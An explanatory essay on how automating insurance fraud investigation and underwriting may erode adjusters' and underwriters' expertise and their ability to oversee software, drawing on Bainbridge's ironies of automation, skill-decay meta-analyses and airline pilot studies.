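# Deskilling and the loss of human expertise when insurers automate fraud investigation and underwriting

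## How insurers investigate fraud and underwrite, and what they have handed to software

Insurance companies collect premiums from many customers and pay for the losses of a few. They rely on two kinds of judgement to stay solvent. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. Claims handling means deciding, after a customer reports a loss, whether the policy covers it, how much to pay and whether the customer's story is true. For most of the industry's history, people made these judgements case by case and learned to make them by doing so. Insurers now give a growing share of the work to software, while their employees remain answerable for the results. Those employees may lose the skill to check the software, and newcomers may never gain it. There appear to be few direct measurements of that skill among underwriters and fraud investigators, so much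 of the argument depends on which steps of the work insurers have moved to software.

### A motor claim

A driver reports that another car has hit hers at a junction. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss. The insurer opens a file, confirms that the policy was in force and assigns the file to a claims adjuster, the employee who examines a claim and decides or recommends what to pay. The adjuster reads the policy, takes statements from both drivers, judges who was at fault, looks at the damage, estimates the repair cost and negotiates a settlement.

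Meanwhile the adjuster watches for red flags, features of a claim that adjusters have learned to associate with fraud, such as a policy bought a week before the accident, damage that does not fit the collision described, or a repair shop that appears in other suspicious claims. One red flag proves little, since honest people also crash newly insured cars. When several appear together, the adjuster refers the file to the special investigation unit (SIU), the insurer's team for suspected fraud. The SIU interviews witnesses, inspects the vehicle and checks records. The insurer then pays, negotiates or refuses, and a customer who disagrees can appeal.

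Insurers now use several kinds of software along this route. The oldest kind applies written rules, such as "refer any injury claim made within thirty days of the start of the policy". Statistical models fitted to past claims produce fraud scores, which rank claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Image-recognition tools analyse photographs of the damage, and language models summarise the paperwork. Deloitte, a consultancy, interviewed 17 chief claims officers at American property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, homes and businesses. It says such tools can sort damage photographs, estimate repair costs, draft first assessments and flag anomalies, among other tasks. It leaves adjusters the claims that may end in court, the disputed policy wordings and the distressed customers.

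Tools vary widely in how much they leave to people. According to the trade publication Coverager, an evaluation tool from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state insurance regulators, separates systems that support a person, augment a decision or automate a process. One system in a claims department may do more than one of these. The regulators' survey of motor insurers used similar terms. *2021 Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2022) reported that insurers tended to automate the assignment of claims and to augment the setting of settlement amounts, while their fraud models mostly referred claims for further investigation. A high fraud score therefore usually leads to an inquiry rather than an automatic refusal.

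The South African scoring platform Veritas scored more than 150,000 claims in 2026 and flagged over 10,000, about one in fifteen, according to ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims*. Investigators found fraud in more than 2,100, roughly a fifth of those flagged. These are the vendor's own figures, and they do not include a fraud rate for the 140,000 or so claims that the platform let through. Still, they show how much work is left for people after scoring, because most flagged claims did not end in a finding of fraud and somebody had to establish that. At the South African insurer Discovery Life, this work means site visits, calls to the treating doctor or referral to a medical panel, as *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims* (Malinga, 2026) describes.

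Newer tools may account for only a minority of the fraud that insurers detect. Zurich's British business found £109.3 million of fraudulent claims in twelve months and attributed £17.9 million of that, about a sixth, to advanced analytics and AI, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. The article does not break down the rest.

### A life insurance application

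A forty-year-old woman applying for life insurance fills in a form about her health, her family's health, smoking, work and income, and signs consents that let the insurer obtain her records. Under traditional underwriting, an examiner then measures her blood pressure and takes blood and urine samples. The underwriter may also order an attending physician's statement, her own doctor's report on her medical history. The Zebra's *Understanding underwriting*, a consumer guide, lists the other usual sources: her driving record, her prescription history and the MIB database, which holds earlier insurance applications and the conditions reported in them.

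The underwriter uses this material to place the applicant in a risk class, which sets her premium. In a survey of 31 companies, Seeman and Goehrke (2023, *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting*) found that American insurers most often use four classes for people who do not use tobacco and two for those who do. Some applicants fall below the standard classes and pay more, and some get no offer. Much of the underwriter's skill lies in comparing the records. A prescription for a beta blocker may point to heart disease, but doctors also prescribe the drug for migraine and stage fright, so the underwriter has to use the rest of the file to work out why it was prescribed.

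Since 2012 American life insurers have offered accelerated underwriting, which waives the examination and the samples for applicants who look like good risks. Software checks whether the applicant's age, the product and the sum insured qualify, then collects electronic records. A rules engine applies the insurer's written underwriting rules to these records, and in some companies a predictive model also uses them to estimate the applicant's risk. A clean file can go straight to an offer, while an unclear one goes to an underwriter or back to the full process with its blood test. Underwriters also handle exceptions to the rules, cases too large for the software's limits, and requests from sales agents who think a client deserves a better risk class.

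Few life insurance applications in the United States are processed without an underwriter. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 life insurers, found that about 12% of applications were. Another 47% qualified for an accelerated path that was not fully automated, and 41% took the traditional one. Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, which covered 27 insurers, found that a similar share, 11%, were accelerated without human review. Those insurers predicted on average that 49% of their business would need no underwriter by 2030, and some gave a shrinking supply of underwriters as a reason. The forecast may be too high, because Munich Re also found that overall acceleration rates had barely changed since 2020. Medical records are one obstacle. Only a quarter of the programmes routinely used electronic health records, and in the earlier survey by Seeman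 and Goehrke, an underwriter almost always read those records in full.

Speed is the main attraction. Gen Re reports an average of 9 days to a decision on accelerated files, against 28 on traditional ones. The drawback is that some smokers and some sick people end up in classes where they do not belong, so the insurer must expect more deaths than under full underwriting. Insurers call this excess mortality slippage, and about two-thirds of those that estimated it put it between 6% and 15%. To track it, 59% of the companies use a hold-out sample, which is a set of cases picked at random for people to decide in full even though the software could decide them. The sample is meant to check the software and its pricing, but it also means that underwriters go on deciding some ordinary files.

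### The extent of automation in 2026

By 2026 insurers were using models to price almost all personal policies and had automated some decisions on the simpler ones, but people still made most decisions on complex commercial risks. WTW's *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026) found that close to 80% of 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada used advanced pricing models, but only 33% used advanced analytics to detect claims fraud, 16% used AI to augment underwriters and 14% had straight-through processing of claims. Straight-through processing means handling a claim or application from start to finish with no human decision. Its use varies by country. The American figure for life applications is 12%, while FF News carries a British platform's figure of 62% for income protection, a product it describes as harder to underwrite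 than life cover. In commercial insurance, where reviewing one submission takes days to weeks, Roy and Singh's *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) states that full automation of decisions "remains rare". A survey of 211 commercial insurance professionals by the software vendor Convr (2026) found that 53.6% had AI in at least one live underwriting workflow, but that workflow may only extract data from brokers' documents. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers used generative AI, though most of those users were still at proof of concept. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) notes that only 84 of the 957 reported uses involved agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with some autonomy. NAIC's *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance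 Commissioners* (2025) gives a higher figure for AI, 88% of American motor insurers, but this includes companies that were only planning or exploring its use and comes from a survey published in 2022.

### How adjusters and underwriters become experts

Experienced adjusters often sense that something is wrong with a claim before they can say why, because they have handled so many claims. Someone who has handled two thousand rear-end collisions knows how soon people usually report them, how a bumper gives way at low speed, and how vague an honest witness tends to be about distances. A staged crash stands out from these routine claims, perhaps because both drivers tell the story in the same words. An adjuster who saw only suspicious claims would have nothing to compare them with.

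Trainees then learn by comparing files. A senior underwriter might put two applicants with the same blood pressure in different classes because one has taken medication steadily for ten years and the other stopped last spring. A trainee who sees both files and hears the reason learns which detail mattered. Formal training covers little of this. Chief claims officers told Deloitte that bringing in a new adjuster costs 8,000 to 10,000 dollars in the first year, mostly for insurance basics, procedures, compliance and computer systems, so adjusters learn the finer skills on the job.

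Adjusters and underwriters both get little feedback on whether their decisions were right. An adjuster who pays a fabricated claim will usually never hear of it again, and if a suspicious claimant withdraws, the adjuster doesn't learn whether the suspicion was right. Confirmed cases are also few. According to Malinga, Discovery Life handles over 9,000 claims a month and puts fraud below 0.5% of claims, which works out at around 45 a month or fewer for the whole department. Underwriters wait longer still. A forty-year-old applicant may live another half century, and if she dies next year, that does not show the decision was wrong, because every risk class contains some early deaths. Insurers see no outcome for the applicants they turned away. Much of the useful correction therefore comes from colleagues, such as a supervisor who reviews the file, an investigator who reports back, or an auditor.

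This explains why human expertise is fragile, but it also weakens the case for that expertise. When people learn outcomes late or never, they can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and a model fitted to many thousands of files may find patterns that no one could see in a single career. Some fraud is also impossible for one insurer to detect from its own claims. ITWeb describes a case in which claimants lodged funeral claims with four insurers within about a week, all for the same woman, who had died in Mozambique years before. Each claim looked ordinary to the insurer that received it. The Veritas platform linked them because it held data from all four. Field investigators then had to obtain the admissions that proved the fraud, a skill the platform did not replace.

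### Kinds of lost expertise, and failures of checking

Loss of expertise is an umbrella term, and the things under it have different causes and call for different remedies.

Deskilling is the redesign of a job so that it needs less skill, whoever holds it. If an insurer stops sending adjusters to look at damaged cars and has them approve estimates that software makes from photographs, an adjuster with twenty years' experience has a deskilled job from the first day, even though she has lost none of her knowledge. In Deloitte's analysis of American job advertisements from 2019 to 2024, vehicle inspection and damage assessment fell in rank while negotiation and critical thinking rose, which hints at such a change. But advertisements are weak evidence of what people do at work, and the rise of the other skills suggests that the job has changed as much as it has shrunk.

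Skill decay is a person's loss of an ability through lack of use. For example, a life underwriter who used to read laboratory results every day might spend five years handling only applications without them. When she then gets a full file, she works slowly and misses a pattern in the liver tests that she would once have caught. Practice might bring the ability back.

Newcomers fail to acquire skill when the work that would have taught them is automated, which some writers call never-skilling. For example, a recruit may join an SIU after the insurer has installed a fraud score and receive only claims that the model has flagged. He never becomes familiar with ordinary claims, and a refresher course would not help because he never had that knowledge. Insurers also lose expertise when experienced staff leave. The claims officers in Deloitte's interviews reported average attrition of 20% and said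 they lost nearly six years of experience with each departure.

Human oversight means that a person has the duty and the practical ability to understand, question and overrule a system's output. Even a skilled person can fail to provide it through automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system too little. The prototype that Roy and Singh built for commercial underwriting shows how this can happen. One run of a language model drafts a recommendation, a second run criticises the draft as a sceptical reviewer would, the first revises it, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. In a test on 500 cases, the model would have wrongly accepted 18 risky ones without the reviewer and 5 with it. An underwriter using the version with the reviewer would meet one such error in every hundred files, and after some weeks of sound recommendations she may stop opening the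 source documents.

Automation bias means following a system's output despite contrary evidence, or missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, an adjuster sees rust in a photograph of a supposedly fresh dent, but the fraud score is low, so he assumes the rust has an innocent explanation and pays the claim. Unlike the underwriter who stopped opening the documents, he looked at the evidence but gave the score more weight.

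## Bainbridge's ironies of automation, applied to an insurance office

An underwriter who has stopped opening the source documents is in much the same position as a control-room operator who has stopped looking at the dials. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators end up in that position and why it matters. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial processes. Her five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms, with no experiment of her own. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect. Engineers automate a plant partly to depend less on its operators, but she argued that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the operator who remains.

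In such a plant, an automatic controller holds temperatures and pressures steady while an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. An insurer divides the work similarly when software settles the ordinary files and a person handles the rest and is responsible for all of them.

### The tasks nobody could automate

Bainbridge began with designers, who may see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in the plant, and the operator is left with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

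In life underwriting, the files that the rules engine cannot settle might include an applicant with a rare blood disorder and another whose doctor's letter contradicts her prescription record. These files otherwise have little in common. *Why AI Demands a New Insurance Talent Model* (2026), from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes an underwriter who might now review 200 straightforward submissions a month and would in future concentrate on 10 or 15 edge cases. These numbers illustrate a forecast and don't come from a real office. If they prove roughly right, the underwriter will lose the ordinary files that make odd ones stand out, and the relief of an easy file after a hard one. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. In Intelligent Insurer's *AI demands a rethink of insurance roles and expertise*, BCG's Nathalia Bellizia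 similarly warns that insurers may exhaust experienced staff with complex cases while removing the repetition that builds expertise in juniors.

### Taking over from the software

When the automatic controller fails, the operator has to run the process by hand. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct himself. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. He may also not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Yet he takes over only when something is already wrong, which is when he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

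Although underwriting isn't manual work, an underwriter can also come to doubt her own skill. Suppose she hasn't priced a diabetic applicant unaided for three years, and the software offers a premium that looks too low to her. Either the software is wrong or she is out of date, and the less she has practised, the more reasonable it is for her to doubt her own judgment. If the insurer has to withdraw a faulty rule, she may have to work through several hundred such files at once.

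Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice leaves people with facts they don't fully understand and soon forget. A course on liver tests will therefore not replace working on files in which an underwriter has to decide what a liver test means. Practice with feedback was already hard to get in insurance, and it becomes harder when software settles a file that colleagues would otherwise have discussed.

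Bainbridge also observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. Insurers may now be at the same stage. PwC's *AI and the insurance workforce* reports from the consultancy's own projects that AI often concentrates expertise in small, experienced groups as automation takes over routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users of AI agents may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts. If so, a trial in which veteran adjusters catch the software's errors in 2026 is weak evidence of how well adjusters will catch them in 2040.

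An operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to build a set of predictions and decisions, rather than a memory of raw readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly has much less to act on. This matters less for an underwriter with a single life application, who can spend an hour reading the file, than for an investigator. Her picture includes which clinics bill together and which accident story has begun to circulate, and she builds it over months of cases because one file doesn't contain it.

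Software can also affect learning when it only gives advice. Charles Taylor, an insurance services firm, says many of its predictive models flag suspected fraud, help the user understand what the issue may be and point the investigator towards the next step. Bainbridge thought that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps for themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She also wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that he never had to think about it. Charles Taylor lists deskilling among the risks it has to guard against.

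### Checking a system that judges better

Many operators only have to watch the controller and call for help if it goes wrong. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some managers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a modern equivalent, in which a user keeps reviewing and approving an AI agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. An adjuster who ticks a box to confirm she has considered the evidence may be doing the same.

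Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is automation complacency, which experiments with pilots and laboratory volunteers have tested. It fits an adjuster's work better than the half-hour limit, which does not carry over directly because an adjuster works through separate files and has something to do on each.

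Bainbridge's strongest objection was that even a perfectly attentive operator "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more precise criteria. The operator cannot check each step as it happens, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions. When the operator disagrees with the computer, he has no good basis for deciding which is right.

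An investigator faces this problem when a model trained on a million claims gives a low fraud score to a claim she finds suspicious. If her judgement is usually worse than the model's, she will do harm on average by overruling it, but if she never overrules it, she adds nothing.

The argument applies fully only when the person and the software use the same information to answer the same question. An adjuster who has phoned the claimant has information that the model lacks, and an underwriter can see that page three of a doctor's report is missing. People can also check a model afterwards by investigating a few hundred low-scoring claims and counting the frauds, even if nobody could have verified any single score at the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates judgement about what counts as success from the skill of evaluating output, and suggests that only the skill of evaluation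 clearly erodes without practice. A claims director who could no longer recognise a staged crash could still decide how much evidence the insurer should require before accusing a customer.

### Fast failures and slow ones

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's paper to office work with language models and asks whether the two settings are comparable. For insurance, the biggest difference is time. Bainbridge sorted failures by speed, on a scale from seconds to minutes. For faults that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. For slightly slower faults, thoroughly practised responses might gain the operator some time. With a few minutes to spare, an operator might work out what was happening and shut the plant down by hand.

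A bad underwriting rule can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a life insurer sells 10,000 policies a year under a new rule and has priced them for one death a year per thousand customers. The rule lets in enough undisclosed smokers to raise deaths by 10%. In the first year the insurer expects 10 deaths and on average gets 11, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction. If the insurer expects *D* deaths, chance typically moves the count by about √*D*, so an excess of 0.1*D* is at least twice that size only when *D* is at least 400. With steady sales and no cancellations, the insurer passes 400 expected deaths in total in the ninth year, after selling more than 80,000 policies under the rule. Rising death rates as customers age would shorten the wait, and cancellations would lengthen it. Blood tests on a hold-out sample could reveal the smokers much sooner than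 death claims would.

The slow pace of insurance work helps the insurer in one respect. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An underwriter who doubts a rule can consult the manual, ask a colleague and sleep on it, so Bainbridge's points about quick reactions apply less to insurance. But the underwriter can use that time only if something makes her suspicious, which requires her to remember what a normal file looks like. Bainbridge's points about knowledge and monitoring therefore apply more.

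Industrial plants can also fail quietly. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Barry Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives an example in his 2017 tribute to her, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. A Boeing 747 flying to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft then went into a spiralling dive before the crew recovered it.

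Strauch also describes an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in a control room hundreds of miles away, but for more than 17 hours the operators thought they indicated a harmless break in the flow, and they restarted the pumps twice. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. Insurers should therefore not rely too heavily on alarms. If injury payments rise by 8%, a claims department can attribute the rise to medical inflation, and someone needs to know the claims well enough to doubt that.

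Insurers can also reopen a past decision, which plant operators cannot do. They can give a three-year-old application to another underwriter or run it through a corrected rule. But the file contains only what the insurer collected at the time. If the rule waived a blood test, there is no sample to go back to, and once a car is repaired, nobody can inspect the dent. Some errors also cannot be undone once they are found. The insurer usually cannot raise a guaranteed premium to make up for its own faulty rule, and an applicant it refused may have gone without cover.

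An insurer is also more likely to discover that it has refused an honest claim than that it has paid a fraudulent one, because the honest customer has a reason to complain and the fraudster has every reason to keep quiet. The insurer can therefore learn from complaints that its fraud model is too harsh, but it can learn almost nothing from them about whether the model is too lenient.

### Bainbridge's remedies at an insurance desk

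Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. An insurer could have each underwriter decide several ordinary files a week before seeing the software's recommendation. This would take some time but carry little risk, since a second person could review the decision before the offer went out. Companies may still not do it. Strauch notes that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

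Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on work was impractical. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires a realistic and expensive one. Insurers can use their archives as a cheap simulator by hiding the outcome of a closed claim and asking a recruit to investigate it. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An archive has a similar gap, since only the frauds that somebody caught are labelled as fraud. Strauch adds that the pipeline controllers had also trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture.

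Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Gradual decline is hard for the person monitoring a system to notice, although engineers often admire equipment that gets gradually worse instead of stopping. For example, an underwriting system might search a prescription database and find no match because someone has misspelt the applicant's name. If the system treats this as "no prescriptions", a sick applicant looks healthy and the file goes straight to an offer. If it stops and reports that the search failed, a clerk can correct the spelling. Insurers could adopt this remedy without preserving any rare human skill, though it works only for failures that the designer has foreseen.

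Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work at a speed and with methods and criteria that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The person can then trace a decision they disagree with back to the step they dispute. A rules engine can list the rules it applied to an applicant, but a statistical model that combines several hundred variables has no such sequence to trace. Replacing the model with something simpler might reduce accuracy, so the insurer has to decide whether decisions its staff can check are worth more than decisions that are slightly better on average.

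Bainbridge rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An insurer that secretly put false low scores on live claims would run the same risk, and some of its customers would bear the consequences. Telling staff to check everything is not enough either. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Similarly, an underwriter who fully assesses every file and then compares her answer with the software's is doing more work than she did before the insurer bought it.

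Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where shutting down was simple and cheap. This approach suits insurers better than airlines, because an insurer can suspend a doubtful rule overnight and send the applications to underwriters. The main drawback is delay. The insurer also needs enough underwriters who can still do the work.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on real problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also calls for deliberate investment in maintaining overseers' skills. That is awkward for an insurer that bought the software to save on staff. A claims department with few visible errors will find it hard to justify a larger training budget, even though its adjusters are out of practice because they have so few errors to correct.

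### Later assessments

Reviewers have mostly found that the ironies persist. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology and concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. Strauch reached a similar conclusion from transport and pipeline accidents, several of which he had helped investigate. Both works looked for problems where they were likely to appear, so they show that Bainbridge's mechanisms are real, but not how often they cause harm.

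Strauch also supplies the main counterevidence. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, but by 2017 they had become rare. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer supervision and better training, along with systems that warn pilots of high ground and approaching aircraft. Automation can evidently weaken some human skills and still make the operation safer overall. Similarly, a fraud model might leave adjusters less able to spot fraud unaided while helping the insurer catch more of it.

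Unlike insurance, however, aviation has governments that investigate crashes and publish the causes, and airlines and manufacturers act on them. Even so, Strauch found three accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which crews left their speed to an automatic system and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. A mispriced life policy is harder to notice than a crash, and no public agency reports on why the underwriter accepted the software's offer.

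He also pointed out that automation can conceal a weakness a person already had, a problem Bainbridge had not described. The captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed flight examinations before passing on a second attempt. According to a colleague, he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On the night of the accident, the autopilot held the flight path but did not control airspeed, and he let the speed fall too low. An adjuster who approves whatever the software recommends will also have a good record as long as the software is right, and her manager may not learn that she cannot assess a claim until the software makes a mistake.

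In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) mostly extend Bainbridge's argument. They define an irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, and they find such ironies in training, procedures and design as well as automation. They argue that this happens because engineers treat people as unreliable machine parts and try to remove the variation in how they work. But actual work always differs from what managers imagine, and people close the gap by adapting. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitoring display before each operation to make it usable. Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise a "substitution principle" that they say Bainbridge did not address explicitly. This is the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything around it. An insurer makes this assumption if it gives damage estimates to software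 and expects adjusters to keep spotting staged crashes, even though they learned what a real crash looks like by estimating damage.

Their defence of human variation is harder to accept for insurance than for an operating theatre. The anaesthetists could see at once whether a rearranged display worked. An adjuster who departs from the claims manual may be responding to a detail its writers did not anticipate, or she may distrust people who hesitate on the telephone. Two customers with the same loss could receive different payments because different adjusters handled their claims. To tell good departures from bad ones, the insurer would have to learn what really happened in those claims, and it never finds out in most cases.

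## Pilots and laboratory monitors: the classic evidence on skill decay and complacency

Bainbridge claimed that people lose skills they do not use and stop checking equipment that usually works. Psychologists have tested both claims for decades, mostly in laboratories and flight simulators. Because insurance work differs from flying, some of their findings apply to it much better than others.

### How fast unused skills fade

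Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 53 articles in which people learned a task, went without practising it and then took a second test. Tasks in this literature range from typing and piano playing to simulated moon landings. To compare them, the researchers expressed every loss in the same unit:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

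A *d* of −1 means the average person has fallen from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile. The average *d* was −0.95 across gaps in practice of all lengths. For gaps of more than a year it was −1.27, or about the 10th percentile, but this figure is based on only three data points, and the paper's abstract gives −1.4 instead.

The losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged −1.52 after gaps of one to two weeks but only −0.65 after gaps of one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. An insurer therefore cannot use the table to determine how many months an underwriter can go without laboratory results before she needs a refresher.

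Arthur and colleagues' comparison between types of task is more useful. They counted a task as cognitive if it involved taking in information, solving problems and making decisions, which describes underwriting well. Cognitive tasks showed a loss of 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Studies that measured accuracy also found about three times as much loss as studies that measured speed. If the same holds in an office, a manager who tracks how many files an underwriter closes each day could see little change while the underwriter makes more mistakes.

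These figures may be too pessimistic for experienced staff. About 88% of the data came from laboratories, where people usually practise a task only until they reach a set standard. Earlier reviews had identified practice beyond that point as the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of the studies they reviewed reported how much extra practice people had, and the amounts varied little. An underwriter with twenty years of experience has had far more practice than laboratory volunteers. A recruit who takes a six-week course and then works alongside software is closer to the people in these experiments.

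Later analyses have revised the estimated rate of decay. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills with a physical component. For gaps of up to a week, the estimated loss of accuracy fell from about 1.0 standard deviations to 0.13. A journal version with newer studies, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports and estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use. At that rate, people lose half of their training gains in about six and a half months.

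That is the largest analysis to date, but it leaves out the skills that matter most to an insurer, such as reading a medical file, because they involve little physical activity. The nearest substitute is *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations, well below the 1998 figure. For gaps in use longer than a day, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. People do lose skills they don't use, but nobody has established how quickly this happens in office work.

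### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Most of these studies stopped people from doing a task altogether. Automation is less drastic because the operator still watches a machine do the task. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average, nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it.

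The researchers took the automation away in stages. In the most basic condition, the pilots flew without the autopilot and without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. All 16 had learned to fly this way, but only two said they practised it even sometimes. They still flew fairly well. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They left the assigned course once. The differences in that phase were not statistically significant.

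The pilots sometimes performed worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when steering by the flight director with automatic throttles, and on 2 of 32 when flying without automation.

The pilots had much more trouble with navigation. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and flew to it. Four then read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but failed to descend to it. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but many no longer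 kept track of where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also made some of the instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the crew. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Eleven checked the other altimeters, which were working, but seven of them still drifted off their altitude, as did all five who did not check. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the group set it off at least four times.

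Casner explained the contrast to Inside Science by comparing hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people repeat until they no longer have to think about them. Cognitive skills, he said, require people to stop and think about the situation and about earlier experience. Insurance work is almost entirely cognitive, so an adjuster whose judgement is out of practice has no manual skill to fall back on, as a pilot does.

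The altimeter test also suggests that human oversight requires more than noticing a problem. An adjuster may notice that a repair estimate looks high, say so to a colleague and approve it anyway. To oversee the software, she also has to compare the estimate with the photographs, work out why it is wrong and change the payment. A training exercise that asks staff only to spot suspicious files would not test these later steps, and all 16 pilots would have passed its equivalent for the altimeter.

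Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group who had kept practising, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' past training. Some of the weakness may reflect skills the pilots never had. Seven pilots said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airline's refresher courses, but they did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, the pilots had learned a handful of responses but not a general ability to diagnose faults. An insurer that teaches its adjusters only the ten most common frauds could likewise leave them unable to recognise unfamiliar ones.

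They also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere about 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, and 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Pilots who follow the computer's work closely may keep their navigation skills even though the computer does the navigating. If so, an underwriter might stay in practice by predicting the software's answer before she looks at it. But the correlation comes from 16 people, and it would also appear if weaker navigators were more inclined to daydream.

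### Precision and recent practice

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared airline pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who rarely do. They had 126 randomly selected pilots fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments, and concluded that automation erodes fine control and that long-haul crews in particular need support. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, so comparing them with short-haul pilots cannot fully separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often. Underwriters on complex cases are in a similar position because they handle fewer files and use more software.

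The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test of 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres. Performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for an American airline licence. This seems to contradict Casner's finding that hand-flying held up, but the studies set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and they described what they saw as rustiness, in agreement with a 2010 study by Ebbatson and others. A pilot can be less precise than before and still stay within 300 feet of the right altitude.

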